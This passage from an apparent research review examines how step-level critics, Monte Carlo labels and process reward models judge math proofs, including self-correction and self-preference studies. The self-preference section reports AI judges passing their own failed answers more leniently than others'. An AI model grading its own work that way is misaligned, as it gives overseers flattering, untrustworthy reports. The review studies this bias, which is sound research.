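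The errors that critics miss are often gaps in the argument rather than false calculations. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they agreed at a single point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted both steps, but the human annotators marked both as wrong. The arithmetic slip in the shirt solution is much easier to catch, because a critic can find it by redoing one multiplication.

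### Longer thinking and majority votes

A team with a fixed budget can let a critic think for longer or ask it several times and take a vote. *Hard2Verify* tested both. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised the step-labelling score of gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9 and that of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6. GPT-5 gained about 12% in relative terms. To test voting, the paper collected 32 low-effort judgments of each solution from gpt-oss-20B and simulated majority votes of 4 to 16, which scored about the same as a single low-effort judgment.

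The team's explanation is that checking a proof is sequential work, so many rushed readings cannot replace one careful reading. But Rahman and colleagues did benefit from voting over 16 critiques on easier problems. The difference may be due to the kind of error. Quick readings of an olympiad proof may mostly accept the same unsupported claim, in which case voting would not correct the mistake.

The wording of the prompt also affects how well a critic finds errors. When the team asked GPT-5 for a verdict on every step and took the first "no" as the error, its first-error score rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from the same change. Several weaker critics did worse, with Seed-OSS-36B dropping from 45.2 to 33.6, so anyone using a critic has to test the prompt on that particular model.

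### Checking a proof in pieces

If critics mostly err by passing wrong steps, majority vote is a poor way to combine their verdicts. The alternative is to fail a step if any reading objects to it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule and also changes what the critic reads. Its approach is based on fully formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean so that a program can verify every inference. Translating modern research mathematics into such a language can take months or years, so the paper uses a less strict form of proof.

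A language model first rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them in ordinary mathematical prose. The same model then checks the modules one at a time. Its input for each check is only the module and the statements that module relies on, which it assumes are true. Another call gathers the objections, sets aside trivial ones such as typos, and matches the rest to steps of the original proof. The procedure runs up to eight times.

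One of their examples comes from a solution to a 2024 IMO problem. An early proposition shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma uses the proposition as if it had shown that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. A critic reading the whole proof can easily miss this mismatch, but it is hard to overlook when the critic sees only the lemma and the proposition.

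The modular method found around 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify* when GPT-5.4 mini ran eight times as the critic and an objection from any run counted. A plain prompt under the same rule also found around 90%, but the modular method made 28% fewer false objections per proof. The 90% is not comparable with GPT-5's single-run result, because eight chances to object reduce misses but increase false alarms. It does show that a smaller model's misses differ between runs often enough for repeated reading to help, provided one objection is sufficient.

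Errors in research mathematics are even harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics preprints containing 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged. After eight runs, both the modular method and the plain prompt still missed roughly 40% of them. The researchers also used 16 machine-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run, GPT-5.5 at high effort found 66% of these errors (about 16) with the modular method and 54% (about 13) with the plain prompt. Roughly three quarters of its objections were right under either method. The sample is small and excludes every proof on which the referees disagreed, and GPT-5.5 also decided which objections matched the referees' findings.

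### Models as judges of their own proofs

Nearly all of these results concern a critic reading another model's work. Doubts about whether models can critique their own work go back at least to 2023, when Huang and colleagues argued that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Three of the *Hard2Verify* critics had also written the proofs, so the team could study self-critique in the strictest sense by comparing how each model judged its own proofs and those of the other two.

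Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly rejected about 7% of its own correct steps, compared with 15% of GPT-5's. It also missed more of the wrong steps in its own proofs than in any other model's. GPT-5 had its highest miss rate on Gemini's proofs too, so the simpler explanation is that Gemini's mistakes are hard for any critic to spot, rather than that Gemini cannot see its own errors. All three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, found Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes the easiest to catch. Comparing how well a model critiques its own work and other models' work is therefore not very informative unless the errors are equally hard to spot.

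The team also asked whether checking is easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps in a model's proof that were correct with the share that the model judged the same way as the experts. The second share was higher for all three models on nearly every problem. Researchers call this advantage the generation-verification gap. Self-critique depends on it, because a model can't improve from its own feedback if it judges steps no better than it writes them.

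However, this version of the comparison sets a low bar. Suppose a model writes a ten-step proof and six steps are correct, so its score for writing is 60%. If it then approves every step, it agrees with the experts on the six correct ones, and its score for judging is also 60%. If it instead rejects one wrong step and still approves all the correct ones, its judging score is higher than its writing score. Across all 1,860 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts on about 75%, compared with 58% for approving every step, even though it missed more than half of the wrong steps. The result shows that these models' verdicts contain some information about their own proofs, but not that the verdicts are reliable. Barkallah and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO but was right only 50% of the time when it graded IMO proofs.

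### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains a false statement, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the same words appear at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Only the labeled speaker differs, so if the model corrects the user's error but not its own, the reason cannot be a lack of knowledge.

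Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The test material consists of 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school solutions in which GPT-4.1 had inserted an error, and 448 solutions from PRM800K containing errors that language models had made. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training for reasoning, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

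Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models could clearly correct the error but needed a cue to do so. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with, and in a few cases they corrected errors in their own text slightly more often than errors in the user's.

The 64.5% comes from planted errors that the model had not written, so it is not the share of its own mistakes that a model overlooks. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each one to the same model as if it came from a user. Changing the speaker helped only a little, with the models catching 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes. A better prompt may have helped them catch some of the rest, but much of it is probably beyond the models' knowledge.

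Process supervision also differs from this experiment in how the policy receives its own work. A team that wants step labels usually pastes the finished solution into a new prompt and asks for a verdict, so the policy receives the solution as outside text. This is much closer to the condition in which the models did well. The blind spot is therefore mainly a reason not to rely on a model to correct itself midway through an answer, and is weaker evidence against a separate round of critique.

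Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary instruction datasets consist of polished answers, and the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. Most of the test involved mathematics, but more than 98% of the training examples did not, so the training probably taught the model a habit of checking rather than new mathematical facts.

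Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models when an error was in the user's text and when it was in the model's own reply. The difference had a similar direction across all three sets of test material. Shifting the model's activity in that direction, towards its state for user text, made it correct more of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" also prompts correction but hardly moves the activity in this direction, so at least two separate mechanisms can trigger correction.

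In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu proposed a more mathematical explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state. As the model keeps writing, the disturbance fades if a number called the spectral radius, ρ, is below 1, and otherwise persists or grows. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word like "Wait" restores correction when its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

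The argument has serious problems. When ρ is above 1, the threshold is negative, so any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in this range and write that such a model needs reinforcement learning first. Yet "Wait" worked in Tsui's experiment without any training, in the kind of model they place above 1. To match Tsui's figure, they use ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot. They also assume that a model's own error arises inside it while a user's error arrives as text, but in Tsui's experiment both arrived as text. The training-data explanation has much better support, because Tsui changed the data and the blind spot changed with it.

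### Do judges favour their own work?

A model that can find an error in its own work might still be lenient about it. Many studies have found that language models rate their own answers too highly, a tendency researchers call self-preference. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much of this tendency is real.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) argues that earlier experiments lacked a control. In those experiments, a judge model chose between its own answer and another model's, and the researchers counted how often it picked its own when that answer was worse. But these cases mostly involve questions the judge could not answer well, so it may have been guessing. The control keeps the question and the competing answer but replaces the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. If the judge picks that answer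 just as often, authorship does not explain its choices.

On one set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave 37.6% of its vote to its own inferior answers. After the control, 4.9 percentage points of this remained as self-preference. For Gemma-2-9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B scored minus 7.6, meaning that it favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance. The paper's introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured preference to the judge's uncertainty, but its abstract uses the same number for a different quantity, so the loss of significance is the safer finding to cite.

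Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied verdicts much more like step labels. Their judges answered yes or no to one criterion at a time, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a particular test, and a program determined the correct verdict. For criteria that an answer had failed, the researchers measured how often the judge passed it anyway. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

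On the instruction-following criteria, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The effect was larger on code, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78, gpt-oss-120B had 5.97 and GPT-5 had 20.15, though two of the 12 judges were slightly below 1. GPT-5's verdicts on code were still 97% accurate overall. A judge can have a ratio of 20 while making few errors, for example by passing 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures.

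The ratio also compares different failures. GPT-5 fails fewer tests than weaker models do, and its failures are probably more subtle, just as the errors in Gemini's proofs were harder for every critic to catch. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but unlike Roytburg and colleagues, they do not pair failures on the same question when computing the ratios. Roytburg and colleagues tested only choices between two complete answers, mostly with older models, so their control cannot rule out leniency in single yes-or-no verdicts. The two studies are compatible if some judges have a moderate self-preference and much of the remaining measured preference comes from hard questions.

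Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias on the instruction-following criteria without lowering accuracy, though some bias remained. Whether using other models as judges helps depends on the cause of the bias. If Qwen2.5-7B favours its own answers because they are its own, a different model of the same ability would judge them more fairly. If it favours them because it fails to detect that they are worse, an equally able model will make many of the same mistakes, and only a stronger critic or an outside check will help.

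## How do critic labels compare with human labels and with labels from repeated sampling?

The most common outside check in mathematics is the known answer to the problem. Researchers can use it to filter a critic's verdicts, and since 2023 they have also used it to produce Monte Carlo labels, which need no critic. These labels are an alternative to both human labels and critics.

### How Monte Carlo labelling works

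*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. A model called the completer receives the problem and the solution up to that step, then writes the rest several times. A program compares each final answer with the known one. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard label is "correct" if at least one does and "incorrect" otherwise.

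Suppose a completer continues the shirt solution eight times from each step, with these invented results.

| Solution up to | Continuations that reach $66 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: The discount is $20. | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | correct |
| Step 2: The price is $60. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | correct |
| Step 3: The tax is $8. | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | correct |
| Step 4: The total is $68. | 0 of 8 | 0 | incorrect |

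After step 3, two continuations recalculate the tax as $6 and reach the correct answer, $66. The hard rule therefore labels step 3 as correct, although it is wrong, and places the first error at step 4.

The chance of eventual success depends on the completer as well as the step. Suppose a completer recovers from a certain error in 5% of its continuations. The wrong step gets a "correct" label if at least one continuation succeeds, which happens 19% of the time with four continuations, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. Now suppose the problem is so hard that the completer reaches the answer only 5% of the time from a sound step. With eight continuations, all of them fail 66% of the time, and the sound step gets an "incorrect" label. The success rate is 5% in both cases, so no threshold on that rate can separate the wrong step from the sound one.

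Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of these labels by labelling 160 steps of grade-school solutions by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, 86% of the hard labels were right. With more continuations, the hard labels became less accurate, as expected from the arithmetic above, while the soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. The completer had probably seen these problems in training, which helped it. A completer trained without the questions behind those 160 steps produced markedly worse labels.

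Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions by repeated sampling, and a process reward model (PRM) trained on them was better at choosing among solutions to MATH problems than one trained on the human-labelled PRM800K. This doesn't show that the sampled labels are more accurate than the human ones, because Wang and colleagues give two other reasons for the result. Their dataset was four times as large, and the solutions in PRM800K were written by GPT-4, whereas the PRMs had to rank solutions written by LLaMA models.

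### The Qwen team's comparison

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team published a broader comparison. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on three kinds of label. For the first, they used the Monte Carlo method to label 860,000 samples written by Qwen2-Math-Instruct, with Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct as the completer. For the second, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labelled the same samples, checking each solution in order and stopping at the first error. Its prompt contained the problem and the solution but not the known answer. The third set was PRM800K, with about 264,000 samples left after they removed overlaps with the test problems. They also trained a PRM on the original Math-Shepherd data.

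| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo (860,000 samples) | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Critic (same 860,000 samples) | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

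The first five columns of numbers are F1 scores on ProcessBench. The last column is the average accuracy on seven test sets when the PRM picks one of eight solutions.

Only the two middle rows make a controlled comparison, because they use the same solutions. The critic's labels gave an average F1 score 6.4 points higher than the Monte Carlo labels, but their score was 13 points lower on grade-school problems and 16 points higher on the harder Omni-MATH problems.

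The two PRMs also make different kinds of errors. On OlympiadBench, the Monte Carlo PRM accepted only 41.3% of the flawless solutions, while the critic-trained PRM accepted 97.1%. This is consistent with the completer often failing on hard problems even from correct steps, which would cause those steps to be labeled as errors in the training data. The critic-trained PRM is too lenient. On GSM8K, it accepted 99.0% of the flawless solutions but found the first error in only 44.0% of the flawed ones, compared with 62.3% for the Monte Carlo PRM.

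Human labels gave the best average with the fewest samples. They also transferred well. PRM800K's problems all come from MATH, but the PRM trained on it did best on both Olympiad-level sets. Some of the ten-point lead over the critic may come from other differences between the datasets, because the human set also differs from the others in its problems, its size and the model that wrote the solutions.

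The critic is also better than the table suggests. When Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct directly, it scored 61.2, almost 15 points more than the PRM trained on its labels and nearly five more than the PRM trained on human labels. This is probably because a small PRM, which gives a score without writing out any reasoning, cannot reproduce everything a large critic does. The PRM trained on human labels presumably loses something in the same way, so its score of 56.5 doesn't measure how well people find errors.

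The critic in all of this work was a larger model related to the policy, so none of it is self-critique. A policy that labelled its own solutions might do much worse. For instance, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores only 19.9 on ProcessBench when prompted as a critic.

### Why the order reverses on best-of-8

The three main datasets rank in opposite orders on best-of-8 and ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-8 counting only the final answer, which gives a PRM full credit for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. In the shirt solution in which the two mistakes cancel, a good step checker gives the false tax rule a low score and may choose a different solution, possibly one with a wrong total. A PRM that predicts eventual success gives every step a high score and picks this solution, which counts as correct.

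Across its four parts, ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer but contain wrong steps. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which come from repeated sampling, located the error in about 4% of them, compared with about 33% for the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels.

There is also evidence that many PRMs mostly judge the answer. For four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's own, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Since the lowest score has the most influence on a solution's total score, these PRMs were often ranking solutions by their last line. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains the discrepancy similarly, arguing that Monte Carlo labels are a good signal of the quality of the whole solution, which suits best-of-N, while a strong critic's labels are more informative about where the error is.

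These explanations are plausible, but the reversal is small. The three PRMs are within one percentage point of each other, and about two thirds of the gap between the Monte Carlo and human versions comes from Minerva Math, one of the seven test sets. The scoring rule matters nearly as much as the labels. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gave 64.9% for the PRM trained on human labels and 65.3% for the critic-trained PRM. Ranking solutions by their lowest step score instead raises the human-label PRM to 65.6%. In their preliminary runs, a simple majority vote over the eight answers reached 66.2%, higher than any of these PRMs. Best-of-8 results are therefore weak evidence of which labels are more accurate, and the 16-point gap on ProcessBench between human and Monte Carlo labels is much stronger.

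### Keeping what two methods agree on

Critic labels and Monte Carlo labels tend to be wrong for different reasons. A critic can accept a false claim that sounds plausible, while a completer can reach the right answer from a wrong step or miss it from a correct one. Consensus filtering therefore keeps only the solutions on which both methods agree, about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on these solutions clearly beat the Monte Carlo PRM on ProcessBench and roughly matched the PRM trained on critic labels, with less than half the data. The three PRMs hardly differed on best-of-8.

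Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure with three million Monte Carlo samples, of which 1.5 million passed the filter. Hard and soft labels worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were much better on both tests afterwards. Soft labels give many correct steps a value below 1 because the problem is difficult, and eight continuations provide only a rough estimate of that value.

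The team tried stricter thresholds, counting a step as correct only if more than one eighth of the continuations succeeded, then more than two eighths, and so on. Results got worse as the threshold rose. A threshold of one half would have rejected the wrong tax step, which had a soft label of 0.25, but it would also have rejected sound steps on every problem that the completer usually gets wrong.

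The final PRMs were trained on filtered hard labels. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3. The 7-billion-parameter model located the error in about 56% of the solutions that had right answers but wrong steps. It also outperformed majority voting on all seven best-of-8 test sets, with an average of 67.6%.

The 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 12 points higher than the critic that had helped label its data. Filtering the labels for agreement with the known answers probably removed many of the critic's mistakes, but this cannot fully explain the gap, because in the smaller run the filtered labels only matched the critic's. The final run also had more data and included solutions from newer models, and the published comparisons do not separate these effects.

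Like Critic-CoT's filter, this one handles solutions poorly when their mistakes cancel. The Monte Carlo method usually finds no error in a shirt solution that ends in $66. The filter then discards the solution if the critic marks the tax rule as wrong, and keeps it as flawless otherwise. As a result, it seldom keeps an example that would train the PRM to reject a right answer reached by wrong reasoning.

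### Repairing Monte Carlo labels without a critic

Another way to handle noisy labels is to work out when the completer can be trusted. Ding and colleagues used four models as completers on ProcessBench, where the true location of the first error is known. The Monte Carlo labels were wrong 56.2% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 51.8% of the time with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. These error rates are compatible with the 86% accuracy in *Math-Shepherd*, which is for single steps of easy problems. Even at that accuracy, a method with independent errors would label every step of an eight-step solution correctly only 30% of the time.

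The SCAN method first measures how often the completer solves each problem from scratch. Labels that place the error too early mostly come from problems that the completer seldom solves, so SCAN uses only problems with a high success rate. It treats every step as correct in solutions with right answers and samples continuations only for solutions with wrong answers.

SCAN then makes two corrections. First, it divides a step's soft label by the completer's success rate on the problem, up to a maximum of 1. If a completer solves a problem 25% of the time and also succeeds 25% of the time from a given step, the step has not hurt its chances, and the corrected label is 1. If the completer always solves the shirt problem, the 0.25 for the wrong tax step stays at 0.25. Second, SCAN assumes that the completer's results will place the first error too late, so it applies soft labels to the two steps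 before the apparent first error and hard labels to the steps before those. In the table of invented results, the apparent error is at step 4, so step 3 gets 0.25 instead of "correct".

When Ding and colleagues tested the denoising on ProcessBench, the share of wrong labels fell to 19.1% for the Llama model and 29.4% for the Qwen model. A PRM trained on 101,000 samples written and labelled by a model with only 1.5 billion parameters had an average F1 score of 56.8. With 197,000 samples from three small models, the score was 59.1. Both scores are slightly above the 56.5 for PRM800K.

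The better SCAN model beats the human-trained PRM on grade-school problems, 80.9 to 68.2, but trails it on OlympiadBench, 45.9 to 50.7. It accepts only 47.8% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87.3% for the human-trained PRM, so a policy rewarded by the SCAN model would lose credit for many correct Olympiad-level solutions. In a small check of 60 errors, the PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

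SCAN comes closer to self-supervision than the Qwen team's critic does. The PRM started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had also written and labelled part of the data, and its F1 score rose from 19.9 to 59.1. The answer key made this possible, but Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their labels still miss errors in solutions that end in the right answer. They also found that SCAN and a critic complement each other. In a consensus filter with the critic QwQ-32B, replacing ordinary Monte Carlo labels with SCAN's raised the F1 score from 52.5 to 60.8.

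### Step rewards inferred from final answers

Some methods don't collect step labels. The crudest method marks every step as correct if the final answer is right and as incorrect if it is wrong. *FreePRM* (2025) trains a PRM on such labels but adds a third option, a "buffer" that absorbs probability when a step's label looks doubtful, so the PRM is not forced to fit every false label.

Implicit rewards are subtler. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model to tell right solutions from wrong ones by comparing its probabilities with those of a fixed reference model. The reward for a whole solution is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the logarithm splits into a sum, and each step gets its own share:

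step reward = β × sum over the step's tokens of log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model),

where β is a constant that sets the scale. Suppose β is 1 and the trained model finds the words of the wrong tax step half as likely as the reference model does. The step's reward is then log 0.5, or −0.69. This means that similar steps tended to occur in solutions with wrong answers, which is weaker than a finding that the step is false.

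Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data unexpectedly brought no further gain. One possible reason is that Monte Carlo labels, like outcome labels, come from known answers, so they may add little information.

PRIME applies the idea during reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, a program first grades the policy's solutions by their final answers and keeps the problems that have both right and wrong solutions. PRIME then uses the grades to update the implicit PRM, and trains the policy on both the step rewards and the final result. These updates keep the implicit PRM current as the policy changes, but they depend on the grades. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only where the outcome is either right or wrong.

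*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes the separate process reward model and computes step rewards from the policy's own probabilities. The policy and the reference model start out identical, so every step reward is initially zero. The rewards then reflect how training has changed the policy, and training still needs outcome rewards to guide those changes. This is a form of self-assessment, but the policy never checks whether a step is true.

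PRMs that use implicit rewards seem to be poor at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them, both called EurusPRM, and each scored about 31 on ProcessBench. Even on grade-school problems, they accepted fewer than half of the flawless solutions. But when Ding and colleagues had PRMs choose among eight solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the better EurusPRM reached 57.4%, compared with 56.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. Like PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, these PRMs can be good at predicting answers without being able to identify which step is wrong.

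### Labels from formal tools

Formal tools can label a step without a known answer because they check whether it follows from its premises. In their survey of process reward models, Zheng and colleagues mention FoVer, which creates training labels with Z3, a program that tests logical formulas, and Isabelle, a proof assistant. The outside information is the rules of logic and mathematics built into the tools, so the labels are very reliable once a step is in a formal language.

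Translating a solution into a formal language is the hard part of checking it formally. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, first used language models to translate solutions to MATH problems into Coq, a strict proof language, which then checked them. This gave the right verdict only 2.2% to 6.8% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the solutions. A looser formal language and a critic that could use Z3 and an algebra program gave the right verdict 92.4% to 95.7% of the time. Without tools, the same critic was still right 87.9% to 90.6% of the time.

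On ProcessBench, the looser system had an average F1 score of 74.1, compared with 78.3 for the larger Qwen PRM, but it scored slightly higher on OlympiadBench. The system needs no training, and Zhou and Zhang use it to check and revise solutions rather than to label data for a PRM.

In the shirt problem, a tool that receives step 3 as "10% of 80 is 8" will confirm it, because the calculation is correct. The tool can detect the error only if the translation also states that the tax applies to the reduced price. A language model has to extract that premise from the question, so if it misreads the question, even a correct formal check can miss the error.

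### How accurate are the human labels?

All these comparisons treat human labels as the standard, but none of the researchers measured how often the labels in PRM800K are wrong. Zhang, Wang, Ding and their colleagues all used the dataset without having new annotators relabel any of it. Wang and colleagues left a thorough comparison of human and automatic labels to future work. They tested their Monte Carlo labels on 160 steps, and the resulting 86% accuracy assumes that their own judgment of every step was correct.

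Studies of other datasets suggest that the errors are not negligible. The DeepMind and ProcessBench teams both had to discard a sizeable share of their data, largely because annotators disagreed. When two annotators following the same rule put the first error in different places, at least one of them must be wrong. Training a PRM on PRM800K with only two classes also requires deciding how to classify the steps marked "neutral", although Wang and colleagues found that using two classes or three made little difference.

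Label errors matter more for some training methods than for others. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that the usual methods, which fit a PRM to each step's label separately, make precise labels critical even though they are hard to obtain. The harm also depends on the kind of error. A PRM can average out many of the scattered mistakes that tired annotators make, but if annotators regularly accept persuasive but incomplete proof steps, the PRM will learn to accept them too.

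The critics' results are harder to interpret without an error rate for the human labels. For example, Rahman and colleagues agreed with a critic's majority vote on 89% of the steps they checked. That makes the critic about as good as a second annotator if two careful people would agree on only 90% of those steps, but far from human accuracy if they would agree on 99%. A direct comparison would require several people, a critic and a completer to label the same solutions. The Qwen team's critic and completer did label the same solutions, but its human labels came from a different set.

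## Can a step critic be trained without human step labels?

Two methods from 2026 train a critic without human verdicts on individual steps. uPRM, from the Swiss university EPFL, also needs no known answers and relies on a language model's own probabilities. TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), led by researchers at Renmin University of China, uses one known outcome per solution. Yang and colleagues argue that a learned judge can enrich a training target but does not change where the target originally comes from. Comparing the two methods therefore requires knowing what outside information each still uses.

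### uPRM scores many solutions together

Gadetsky and colleagues start from the plus-and-minus score for a single solution, which makes a weak critic on its own. They improve it by putting about 13 solutions into one prompt, each with a proposed location for its first error. The joint score is the average of the individual scores, with each solution scored in light of the earlier ones and their proposed labels:

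S(j₁, …, jₙ) = [S(j₁) + S(j₂ given j₁) + … + S(jₙ given j₁, …, jₙ₋₁)] / n,

where j₁ is the proposed location in the first solution, j₂ in the second, and so on.

The earlier labels act as worked examples. Suppose the shirt solution comes after one that takes a discount off the wrong price. If the proposed label for the earlier solution marks that mistake, the model might raise its probability of a minus at the shirt solution's false tax step from 0.70 to 0.90. If the label instead marks a correct step as wrong, the example is misleading and the probability might fall. Labels that follow one consistent standard therefore make each other more probable.

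But a useless pattern of labels can also be consistent. If the labels place the error at step 1 in twelve solutions, the model will predict a minus after step 1 of the thirteenth, whatever that step contains. Labelling every solution as flawless has the same effect. Both patterns earned high joint scores in early runs, so Gadetsky and colleagues subtract a penalty when these two verdicts together make up more than about 75% of a batch. With 13 solutions of equal length, the penalty starts when ten receive either verdict. Other thresholds gave similar results. The rule relies on an assumption about the data, since a batch of mostly flawless solutions would trigger the penalty even if every label were right.

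Thirteen solutions of six steps each have 7¹³, or about 97 billion, possible combinations of labels, so nobody can score them all. Instead, the researchers train a PRM to propose good labels. It is the same model that computes the score, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a small set of added parameters. The PRM reads each solution separately and gives a probability to every possible location of the first error. Training draws one location per solution from these probabilities, the original model computes the joint score, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring locations more likely. The full objective is

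average joint score + γ × average entropy.

Entropy measures how widely the PRM spreads its probabilities. It is zero when the PRM is certain of one location and about 1.61 when five possibilities are equally likely. With γ = 1, the PRM became almost certain of its labels by training step 400. It reached the highest joint scores, but Gadetsky and colleagues warn that it may have been fitting quirks of the score. With γ = 9, its probabilities stayed nearly uniform and it learned little. Gadetsky and colleagues chose γ = 3 from the training curves. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for ordinary training on human labels.

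uPRM still takes several things from outside. The training solutions come from PRM800K, with the human labels removed, and GPT-4 wrote them. All the mathematical judgment comes from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Gadetsky and colleagues state that this model's later training included no step labels, but that does not rule out training on problems with known answers.

### uPRM beats its own starting point but still misses most errors

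The ProcessBench comparison uses the same model, prompt and scoring formula for both critics. The prompted judge scores each solution separately and has no extra training.

| Part | Prompted judge, F1 | uPRM, F1 | First errors located (%) | Flawless solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 37 → 44 | 75 → 89 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 33 → 41 | 61 → 72 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 22 → 35 | 46 → 55 |
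| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 19 → 34 | 44 → 48 |

uPRM improves in every column, and the gains in F1 are largest on the two hardest parts. Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint scoring, although the comparison also includes the effect of training. Even so, uPRM fails to locate more than half of the first errors in grade-school solutions, and it wrongly objects to about half of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions.

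uPRM's average F1 is 48.4. Rahman and colleagues reached 65.1 with the same 14-billion-parameter model, also without known answers, by voting over its written critiques. The training problems differed, but the gap of nearly 17 points suggests that uPRM, whose scoring model must answer without reasoning first, leaves much of the model's checking ability unused.

### Why best-of-8 cannot separate the critics

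Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a supervised PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, using the same base model and solutions as uPRM. Each PRM then picked one of eight solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated for each problem in three test sets. On average, uPRM's choices were correct 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the supervised PRM.

The PRMs' scores on this test are too close together to show that uPRM judges steps as well as a human-trained PRM, or that human labels add nothing. All ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scored 60.0% and the smaller Qwen PRM scored 60.6%, even though their F1 scores for finding errors on ProcessBench are 26.6 and 73.5.

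The difference between uPRM and its supervised counterpart is even smaller. It comes entirely from MATH-500, where 0.2 points is one problem out of 500. On Minerva Math, another of the three sets, the standard deviation of uPRM's score across runs was 2.2 points.

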